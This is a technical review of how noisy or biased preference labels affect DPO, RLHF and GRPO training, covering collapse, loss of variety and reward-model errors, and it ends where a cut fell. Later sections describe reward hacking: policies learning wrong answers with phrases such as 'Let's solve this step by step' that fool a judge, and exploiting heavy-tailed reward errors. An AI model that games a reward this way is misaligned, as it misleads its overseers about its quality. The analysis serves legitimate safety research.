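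Dr. DPO's result shows how discounting surprising labels can backfire once a policy has learned a consistent pattern of errors.

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted test with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The deviations below measure differences in probability for only two answers per prompt, so they cannot be compared with those above.

| Dataset | Flips | DPO | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
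|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

When 5% of labels are flipped, the penalty at least doubles the deviation, so it does more harm than the flips it guards against. At 30%, the penalty's benefit outweighs its harm on SHP and UltraFeedback, and it clearly helps on HH-RLHF, but trimming adds almost no further benefit.

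Developers must also guess what share of labels is wrong. On clean SHP data, assuming 30% flips caused a deviation of 0.018 with hard trimming and 0.007 with soft trimming, so soft trimming is safer when the estimate may be too high. An estimate below the true share invalidates the theoretical guarantee but did not always worsen the results. With 20% targeted flips in HH-RLHF, Trim-K's deviation was 0.082 with an assumed share of 0% and 0.110 with an assumed share of 32%. With the penalty, the assumed share hardly mattered.

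Yang and colleagues also tried choosing the number by comparing each resulting policy with the cleanly trained one on held-out pairs. Only 15 of the 36 chosen values were at least as high as the true 20%, so the value that works best for the policy is a poor estimate of the number of flips. In practice, developers have no cleanly trained policy to compare with.

### From small policies to language models

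Because the theory behind Trim-K covers only log-linear policies, Yang and colleagues also trained a small neural network with eight hidden units on frozen text features. With 30% targeted flips, the deviation was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. The methods ranked in the same order in the log-linear test. Recalculating the shifts every 500 steps reduced the combined method's deviation to 0.106.

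A network this small can't learn new features of the text or memorise thousands of individual labels. The measure compares probabilities for existing answers, so it doesn't show whether the policy would write worse answers. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with eight-billion-parameter models are better evidence that a small, consistent bias can affect generated text, but they don't test trimming.

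Long answers can have larger gradients in a full language model, so removing extreme pairs with Trim-K might help more there, but the pairs removed could be mostly those with long answers. Measuring the shifts would be slow but feasible. Min and colleagues needed about 11 hours to compute and compress the gradients of 100,000 pairs for their reward model, in which they trained only a small set of added parameters.

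## Measurements of collapse in trained models

Researchers use the word "collapse" for several changes in a trained policy that need not occur together and that require different measurements.

### What researchers measure

| Change | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Large margins | Average margin on held-out pairs, or the share of those pairs that the policy ranks correctly |
| Likelihood displacement | Change in the average log-probability of the preferred answers during training |
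| Less variety | Similarity between several generated answers to the same prompt |
| Breakdown into repetition | Share of generated answers that repeat the same tokens or phrases |

A simple measure of variety is the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses it to compare models with people. If a model tells four coffee jokes equally often, the collision probability is 25%. If it tells one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each, the probability is 52%, about the same as for two equally common jokes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) applies the measure to character names in stories by 20 models. The average was 7.3%, as if each model chose from about 14 equally common names.

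Exact matching misses answers that express the same idea in different words. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used a sentence encoder to turn each of 16 answers into a vector and averaged the distances between the vectors. This average can fall even when answers contain more distinct phrases. In one model's stories, training raised a measure of distinct phrases from 0.23 to 0.80 but lowered the average distance between vectors from 0.54 to 0.20.

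### Likelihood displacement

DPO only needs the gap between two answers to grow, so it can succeed while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured this drop in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest falls in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

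| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and other forms of "sure" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as from "Yes" to "yes", and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as from "No" to "Yes", which reverses the answer.

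The cause is how a model scores tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by the hidden state, a vector that represents the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Because the words have similar meanings, much of what they share, including the negation, cancels out in that difference. Scores rise most for the tokens whose vectors point along what remains, whatever those tokens mean.

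For example, suppose each vector has two numbers, the first of which represents negation. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), so training on this pair doesn't move the hidden state along the negation dimension. Moving the hidden state by half the difference raises the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Yes" by 2. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 85%, 5% and 10%, three such moves leave "No" at 30% and "Yes" at 70%, even though the odds of "No" over "Never" increase 400-fold.

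For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the sums of the hidden states, $h_w$ for the preferred answer and $h_l$ for the rejected one:

$$h_w \cdot h_l - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$$

Models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The probability of the preferred answers rose in the groups with low scores and fell further as the score increased in the others. The number of edits needed to turn one answer in a pair into the other did not predict the fall.

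Displacement can also make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from models that already refused most such prompts. They labelled refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to pick the winner when both answers were of the same kind. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO then lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% on the prompts used in training.

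The results were similar when Razin and colleagues chose the winner at random between two answers of the same kind. Most labels in that version were arbitrary, which suggests that comparing such similar answers caused the harm, whichever one won. This test measured refusals but not variety.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked but still discarded most of the dataset. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of preferred answers also prevented the drop, although it increased refusals less than filtering did.

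### Squeezing

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a mechanism that would occur even if no two tokens had similar vectors. It follows from the way a model turns scores into probabilities. If training could adjust each token's score directly, a step of size $\eta$ (eta) that pushes down a rejected token would change the scores by

$$\Delta z_{\text{rejected}} = -\eta\,(1-p_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \Delta z_k = \eta\,p_k \ \text{ for every other token } k$$

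The most probable token therefore gains the most. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and training pushes down the last one with a step size of 1. The new probabilities are 71%, 21%, 7% and 1%. The rejected token loses 4 percentage points, but the most probable token gains 11 because the two tokens in between also lose probability.

In this simple model, the push towards the preferred answer cancels squeezing at positions where the two answers share all their earlier words, so squeezing begins after the answers diverge. Ren and Sutherland show that squeezing is stronger if the rejected answer was already unlikely, as is common when another model or a person wrote it.

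They tested this on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, rephrased versions of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most probable next token at each position in the preferred answers. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. In a 100-token answer, the top token's typical probability would have risen from 32% to 53%.

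Ren and Sutherland suggest that such peaked predictions could explain why some models repeat phrases. But the experiment does not measure repetition, and eight passes is far more training than most of the experiments with flipped labels use.

One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so lowering their probability during DPO causes less squeezing. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained the usual way 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. Before DPO, both figures were 47%, because the model had also learned from worse answers. The fine-tuning step treats both answers in a pair alike, so flipped labels cannot affect it.

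*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that lowering the probability of rejected answers may help DPO generalise better than ordinary fine-tuning, so avoiding this altogether could worsen generalisation.

### Good rankings and broken text

*ECHO*, published in October 2026, examines how a model's text can break down while its rankings improve. The researchers used preference pairs from UltraFeedback and 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. They did not corrupt any labels. Their main loss, which has no reference model, scores each answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score better answers higher.

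After 504 training steps, Llama-2-7B scored the best response highest in 99.5% of unseen driving lists. But 96% of the texts it generated had degenerated, almost all into repetitions of the meaningless token "textt".

The same loss caused collapse in 14 of 17 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters within six times the original amount of training. In 12 of the 14, one token became dominant, while the other two cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". A model counted as collapsed if a single token absorbed most of the probability that other tokens lost, even if its texts still looked normal. In three of the 14, fewer than half of the texts were visibly repetitive, so not all the collapsed models had failed at generation yet.

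A shift in the hidden states caused the collapse. It was nearly the same at every position, for every prompt, and for both preferred and rejected answers. The output layer turns this shift into higher scores for certain tokens. The token that eventually dominated the text typically started 17 to 39 nats below the model's usual choice. A nat is a factor of about 2.7 in the odds, so 20 nats is a factor of about 500 million. A token can dominate once the shift raises it by more than its initial gap.

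The shift barely changes the ranking loss because the loss compares answers with one another. In four collapsing runs, the shift alone lowered the scores of preferred and rejected answers by about 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats on average.

The researchers then added, removed or hid the shift to check that it caused the collapse:

| Intervention | Result |
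|---|---|
| Add the shift to the hidden states of an untrained base model | One token dominates the text on every held-out prompt |
| Add a random vector of the same length instead | No collapse |
| Add the shift without the part that favours the dominant token | The model collapses onto a different token |
| Subtract half of the shift's effect while a collapsed model generates text | The share of degenerate texts falls from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts |
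| Hide the shift from the loss on rejected answers during training | No token takes over in Llama-2-7B |

These tests are strong evidence that the shift causes the repetition. Removing the shift from the collapsed model restored normal text, but the model still didn't answer in the required format, which it had never learned.

Ordinary DPO did not cause this collapse. The table compares loss functions for training Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model, averages log-probabilities over tokens and requires a minimum margin between the chosen and rejected answers. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the base model's.

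| Loss | Amount of training | Gap at which the push almost stops (nats per token) | Degenerate texts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, beta = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, beta = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

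DPO is protected from collapse by the small gap per token that its loss requires. The reference model does not explain this protection, because adding one to the per-token loss made no difference. The gradient of a logistic loss is close to zero once beta times the gap reaches about 5. With a per-token average and a beta of 0.12, this takes an average gap of 42 nats per token. DPO sums the log-probabilities over the whole answer, so at a beta of 0.1 it takes a total gap of 50 nats, or about 0.3 nats per token for answers that averaged 182 tokens.

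After the shorter training, counting repetitions also missed many of SimPO's bad texts. Fewer than 1% of its texts were repetitive or nearly empty, but many were strings of unrelated words, and the reward model scored the base model's text higher on 93% of prompts.

Across 17 training runs of Llama-2-7B, the runs that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to produce worse text. The rank correlation between accuracy and win rate was −0.78, and −0.79 with another reward model as the judge. The runs used different losses, so this does not show that improving a policy's ranking always makes its text worse. The runs that ranked best also moved the most probability away from the base model's likely tokens, and runs that did so tended to have lower win rates. Tripling the DPO training hardly changed ranking accuracy or win rate. But a similar pattern appeared within a single loss when an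 already fine-tuned Llama-3-8B was trained with SimPO, where tripling the training raised ranking accuracy from 67% to 75% and lowered the win rate from 63% to 34%.

One remedy excludes the shift in hidden states from the loss calculation and penalises either its size or its effect on token scores. It prevented collapse in four base models with up to three times the original amount of training, and pairwise accuracy stayed between 94% and 96%. With six times the original amount, other changes in the hidden states could still cause a few tokens to dominate the output.

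### What a flipped label would do

Training on a flipped label makes the better answer less likely, and the lost probability may not go to another good answer. Razin and colleagues' similarity score shows how both answers could become less likely. The score is the inner product of the two answers' summed hidden states minus the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. Suppose the sums have lengths of 10 for a long, good answer and 6 for a short, bad one, and their inner product is 50. The score is 50 − 100 = −50 with the correct label and 50 − 36 = 14 with the label flipped. The higher score means that training on the flipped pair is much more likely to lower the probability of the bad answer, even though it is marked as preferred. Training also pushes the good answer down, and if both fall, the probability would go to text outside the comparison.

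Flipped labels can also contradict the labels on other pairs. Razin and colleagues show that a preferred answer loses more probability if it is the rejected answer to other prompts. This could happen to a standard refusal that is correctly preferred in 90 comparisons and rejected by mistake in 10.

Squeezing is another reason to expect less variety. If a rater mistakenly rejects an unusual but good poem, training lowers the probability of an answer that was already unlikely. Much of the lost probability would go to the policy's most likely words at each point, such as those in a stock opening about the moon. But correct labels have the same effect when they lower the probability of unlikely bad answers, so squeezing doesn't show that noisy data narrows the output more than clean data.

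Random label flips could prevent the collapse in *ECHO*. If 10% of labels are flipped and all pairs share a margin, training stops increasing the margin at 2.2 instead of about 5. With the per-token loss and a beta of 0.12, the gap required to reach that margin falls from 42 nats to 18, or to 12 with 20% flips. On UltraFeedback, collapse occurred when the required gap exceeded about 17.5 nats, the typical lead of the base model's most likely token. By this calculation, 20% flips would be enough to prevent collapse, unless the model memorised individual labels.

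### Labels that favour typical text

A consistent bias in the labels is a more direct cause of lost variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text, and that this preference makes a model's answers more alike. They describe the reward that raters' choices imply as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

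plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a base model, whose probabilities serve as a measure of how typical the text is. If $\alpha$ (alpha) is above zero, raters favour the more typical of two equally good answers.

Alpha was estimated from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored correctness and helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair had equal correctness scores, and the test was whether the more typical answer had the higher helpfulness score. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

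Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; \exp\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

An exponent above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. With an alpha of 0.57 and a beta of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. If the base model produces one of two equally good jokes twice as often as the other, the trained policy would produce it 104 times as often. This effect comes from the labels themselves and adds to the amplification of majority preferences that Xiao and colleagues describe.

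However, the estimates of alpha use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an alpha of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. The exponent is then only 1.06, and the policy would tell the more common joke 2.1 times as often as the other. For a ten-token joke, the exponent is 1.57 and the ratio is 3. The estimates are therefore good evidence that raters favour typical text, but they don't show that the bias is strong enough to cause collapse in long answers.

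Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. Clear, fluent writing is both more typical and more helpful, so part of the estimated alpha may reflect a reasonable preference for better writing. Separating that from a preference for typicality itself would require pairs that are also matched for clarity and style.

Random flips would weaken this bias in the dataset, as they weaken any other preference.

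Zhang, Yu and colleagues' remedy requires no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of asking for one joke. This increased variety in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests. The stated probabilities may not cause the increase, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model for all the answers it could give worked about as well or better. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 93% of the possible answers with this request and 87% with a request that included probabilities. This result casts doubt on the remedy but does not affect the estimates of alpha.

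### Where models lose variety

Preference training is one of several stages that can reduce variety. Karouzos and colleagues measured the effect of each stage in Olmo 3, a family of seven-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The Think models learned from step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, and the Instruct models learned from a wider range of sources. The table shows how much variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

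| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Fine-tuning had already removed most of the variety from the Think models before DPO, so DPO's small effect there does not show that it is harmless. The comparison with the Instruct models is also imperfect, because their training started from the fine-tuned Think model and their 38% loss therefore includes a partial recovery from that model's larger loss.

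Other work places the main loss of variety at the preference stage. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, the sampled answers all had the same basic meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that such differences depend on the training data as well as the method.

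Some loss of variety is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring variety among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming tasks. In creative writing, the number of clearly different stories among 16 samples fell from about 6.9 to 2.6, yet a language model judge chose the trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

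Collapse can be extreme when the answer should be random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly between options picked the same one in over 94% of calls. The paper links this to instruction tuning, but that training includes more than preference labels.

Skobelev and colleagues found that three of four instruction-tuned models gave less varied answers than human survey respondents, with collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times as high. On programming problems, the ratio of model to human collision probability ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models gave more varied solutions than people did. Further fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the ratios close to 1.

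### Random flips and variety

Few studies have directly tested whether random label noise causes mode collapse. Several vary the flip rate, but they measure how well the policy ranks pairs or how often its answers win, not whether its answers become more alike. Wu and colleagues flipped up to 40% of labels, and DPO's ranking accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2%. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, raising the flip rate from 10% to 30% lowered DPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L from 63.6% to 61.5%.

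*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) flipped a different kind of label, which records which of two preferences is stronger. At a flip rate of 50%, one version of the method ranked held-out pairs slightly more accurately than it did without flips, but its generated answers won less often. Ranking accuracy can therefore mislead about how noise affects generated text, as it did in *ECHO*.

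In the film-review experiment by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, the policy occasionally wrote negative reviews when 40% of the preference labels were randomly flipped, which made its output more varied in sentiment. This is weak evidence that random flips can increase variety, but the output varied more only because the policy had learned the task less well.

A direct test would train policies at several label-flip rates and sample many answers to each prompt. It would need to compare variety among the good answers separately, because noisy labels may also make the bad answers more varied.

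## Noisy labels in training with a reward model

In RLHF, a wrong label affects the policy through a reward model, which scores answers that no rater has seen. The reward model can average out many random errors, but training a policy to maximise its scores can magnify the errors that remain.

### How scores become updates

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the score usually applies at the end of the answer, while each token carries its own share of the KL penalty. PPO trains a second network to predict the score. PPO then makes answers that score above the prediction more likely and the others less likely, and limits how far each update can move the policy.

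Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not need a value network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. The variant Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

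### What averaging can repair

Random flips shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores, as they shrink DPO's margins, but with enough data the scores can still rank answers well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true quality of each answer. They drew 300,000 labels from these scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of the labels favoured the answer with the lower score. Each answer appeared in only one comparison, so errors could average out only across answers with similar features.

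Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. With or without noise, the highest true reward they reached grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This matches their theory, in which the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

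Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $n$ normally distributed rewards lies only about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average. Label noise lowers the constant in the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee, but doesn't change this limit.

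Noise could still lower the reward at every dataset size without changing how the reward grows with more data. The Bradley–Terry formula also puts most errors on pairs of answers with similar rewards, where they do the least harm. Picking the best of many answers is a simpler form of optimisation than training a policy with PPO.

### What optimisation can magnify

Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one unit. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then scores about 3.5 units above average, but error accounts for half of that lead. Its true quality is about 1.8 units above average, compared with 2.5 for the answer a perfect reward model would choose. The errors reduce the gain, but choosing from more answers still improves quality.

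Errors in the reward model usually have to be related to answer quality to reduce it. For example, a reward model might overrate a confident tone. If careful answers tend to sound confident, the policy improves at first, but later it may gain more reward from sounding certain than from being right. Researchers call such a fall in true quality over-optimisation.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, observed over-optimisation both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. They trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, which they also used to measure true quality. With noisy labels and a single reward model, PPO needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and this penalty noticeably lowered the final quality.

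They then trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. Using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, reduced the KL penalty needed to 0.01. Averaging the scores did not prevent over-optimisation when the policy picked the best of many answers and the labels were noisy. One model that greatly overrates an answer can still raise the average. However, if raters share a bias, all five models may learn it and give the same wrong score, which neither the lowest score nor the disagreement penalty would detect.

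*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits how much damage a faulty reward can do but does not repair the reward. It also notes that some recent large training runs succeed without one.

### PPO with 40% flips

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues repeated their film-review experiment with a reward model and PPO. They again flipped 40% of the labels, trained the reward model for 1,000 steps and then trained the policy for one pass over the data. The table shows the mean true reward alongside their final DPO results.

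| Training loss | Reward model and PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Unbiased loss | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The unbiased loss from rDPO, applied here to the reward model, recovered most of the lost reward. This suggests that correcting the reward model's training can help even though the policy isn't trained directly on the labels. Smoothing also helped, although it shrinks the gaps between scores even further, so weak rewards can't fully explain the drop in PPO's reward.

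The table is weak evidence that DPO tolerates noise better than PPO. Ordinary DPO's mean reward changed by 0.16 between 400 and 1,000 steps, which is more than the difference between the two methods.

### Random errors in a binary reward

The effect of noise on reinforcement learning is easiest to calculate when answers are simply right or wrong, as in mathematics. Let the true reward $r$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the reward model accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho_+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho_-$, whatever else the answer contains. The average observed reward $\tilde r$ for an answer $y$ is then

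$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid y] = \rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,r(y)$$

The policy gradient is the average of each answer's reward times $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The constant $\rho_+$ contributes nothing, because adding the same reward to every answer gives the policy no reason to prefer one over another. This leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]$$

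If the reward model accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the expected gradient keeps its direction but has 70% of its original length. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves this for Dr. GRPO.

If both error rates equal $\varepsilon$, the factor is $1-2\varepsilon$, the same as at the start of DPO training with random flips. DPO gives wrong labels more weight as training goes on, but the policy gradient does not, so its factor stays constant if the error rates are fixed.

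The KL penalty does not shrink with the reward, so the noise has the same effect on the best policy as a higher beta. Suppose the starting policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. At a beta of 0.1, the best policy solves it 96% of the time under clean rewards and 52% of the time with the error rates above.

### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

In GRPO, noise also changes the standard deviation by which each advantage is divided. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers is right, the reward model accepts a share $\mu = \rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,p$. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the gradient for that prompt is multiplied by

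$$(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

The table uses the same error rates of 10% and 20%.

| Share of right answers | Dr. GRPO's factor | GRPO's factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The update for each prompt still has the correct direction, but GRPO now gives relatively less weight to very hard and very easy prompts. The combined update over many prompts therefore changes direction, even if the error rates are the same for all prompts. Dr. GRPO avoids this when the error rates are the same, but its combined update also changes direction if the reward model is less reliable on some prompts than on others.

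The division can also magnify a single error. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong. With correct rewards, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If the reward model marks one of them as correct, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65. At a 10% false-positive rate, at least one mistake occurs in 57% of these groups. Random mistakes favour different wrong answers each time and cancel on average, but they make training less stable.

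### Errors that depend on the answer

A real reward model usually gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors are not random. They resemble random errors only if they are unrelated to anything the policy can learn to change. El Mansouri and colleagues cite evidence that language model judges accept wrong solutions containing phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step."

Suppose a policy starts with 1% right answers, 5% wrong answers containing such a phrase and 94% other wrong answers. The reward model accepts all the right answers and all the answers with the phrase, so it accepts about 5% of wrong answers. If these errors were random, the best policy at a beta of 0.1 would be right 99% of the time. Because they depend on the phrase, the best policy is right only 17% of the time and gives a wrong answer with the phrase 83% of the time.

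The reward model's error rate also changes during training. At the start, the reward model accepts one in 20 of the policy's wrong answers, but by the end it accepts nearly all of them, because the policy has learned to produce the kind of wrong answer it accepts. An error rate measured before training can therefore be far too low by the end.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

If developers know the two error rates, they can undo the shrinkage. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each observed reward with

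$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_+}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

If 10% of wrong answers are accepted and 20% of right ones are rejected, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The reward therefore averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group's average removes the $\rho_+$ in the numerator, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1.43. Developers could get the same update without the correction by lowering beta to 70% of its value and raising the learning rate by 43%. In ordinary GRPO, the correction has no effect by itself, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore estimate the standard deviation of the true rewards by subtracting the variance that the errors add, and divide by that instead. The estimated variance can be negative in a small group, so they set a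 minimum value.

The first experiment tested Dr. GRPO on mathematics problems with artificial errors. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the false acceptance and false rejection rates in the second column.

| Model and test | Error rates | Clean rewards | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 30%, 40% | 74.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
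| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 30%, 40% | 65.7 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |

The correction helped in every case, but the damage from noise varied greatly between models. The same noise lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by almost nothing. With light noise, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B scored five points higher than the version trained on clean rewards. The correction only restores the clean update on average, so it cannot explain this lead. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the method also acts as regularisation, but the lead could be due to chance.

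They then used existing reward models and estimated their error rates from about 1,500 examples, half of which were correct solutions they had made wrong by changing numbers. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2% of the wrong solutions and rejected 39% of the right ones. With this reward model, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain in these tests. The gains in the other three Dr. GRPO tests on mathematics were 2.3 to 4.5 points. The gains on programming problems were 1.5 and 0.1 points, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong answers.

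Chance may account for some of these gains. With ordinary GRPO and another reward model, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with only the rewards corrected, and 79.1% with the standard deviation corrected as well. Under El Mansouri and colleagues' own theory, correcting the rewards alone leaves GRPO's updates unchanged. They interpret the 3.7-point drop as confirmation that both corrections are necessary, but it is therefore probably variation between runs, and it is larger than most of the gains.

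The method also uses one pair of error rates for all prompts and reduces each score to accept or reject. Changing numbers in a correct solution may not produce the mistakes a policy makes, especially after the policy has learned what the reward model accepts.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A reward model can overrate an answer by any amount, whereas a preference label can only be right or wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens if extreme overestimates are fairly common. Heavy-tailed label noise, in which raters often misjudge clear-cut pairs, is a separate problem, and either can occur without the other.

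A reward model's score can be written as the true quality plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score without limit while its KL divergence from the reference model approaches zero. It does this by answering as the reference model would almost all the time and very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score.

For example, suppose the policy gives answers scoring above $t$ with total probability $1/t$. This raises the average score by about 1 or more, whatever the value of $t$. The table shows the KL divergence (in nats) that this requires for two distributions of scores under the reference model.

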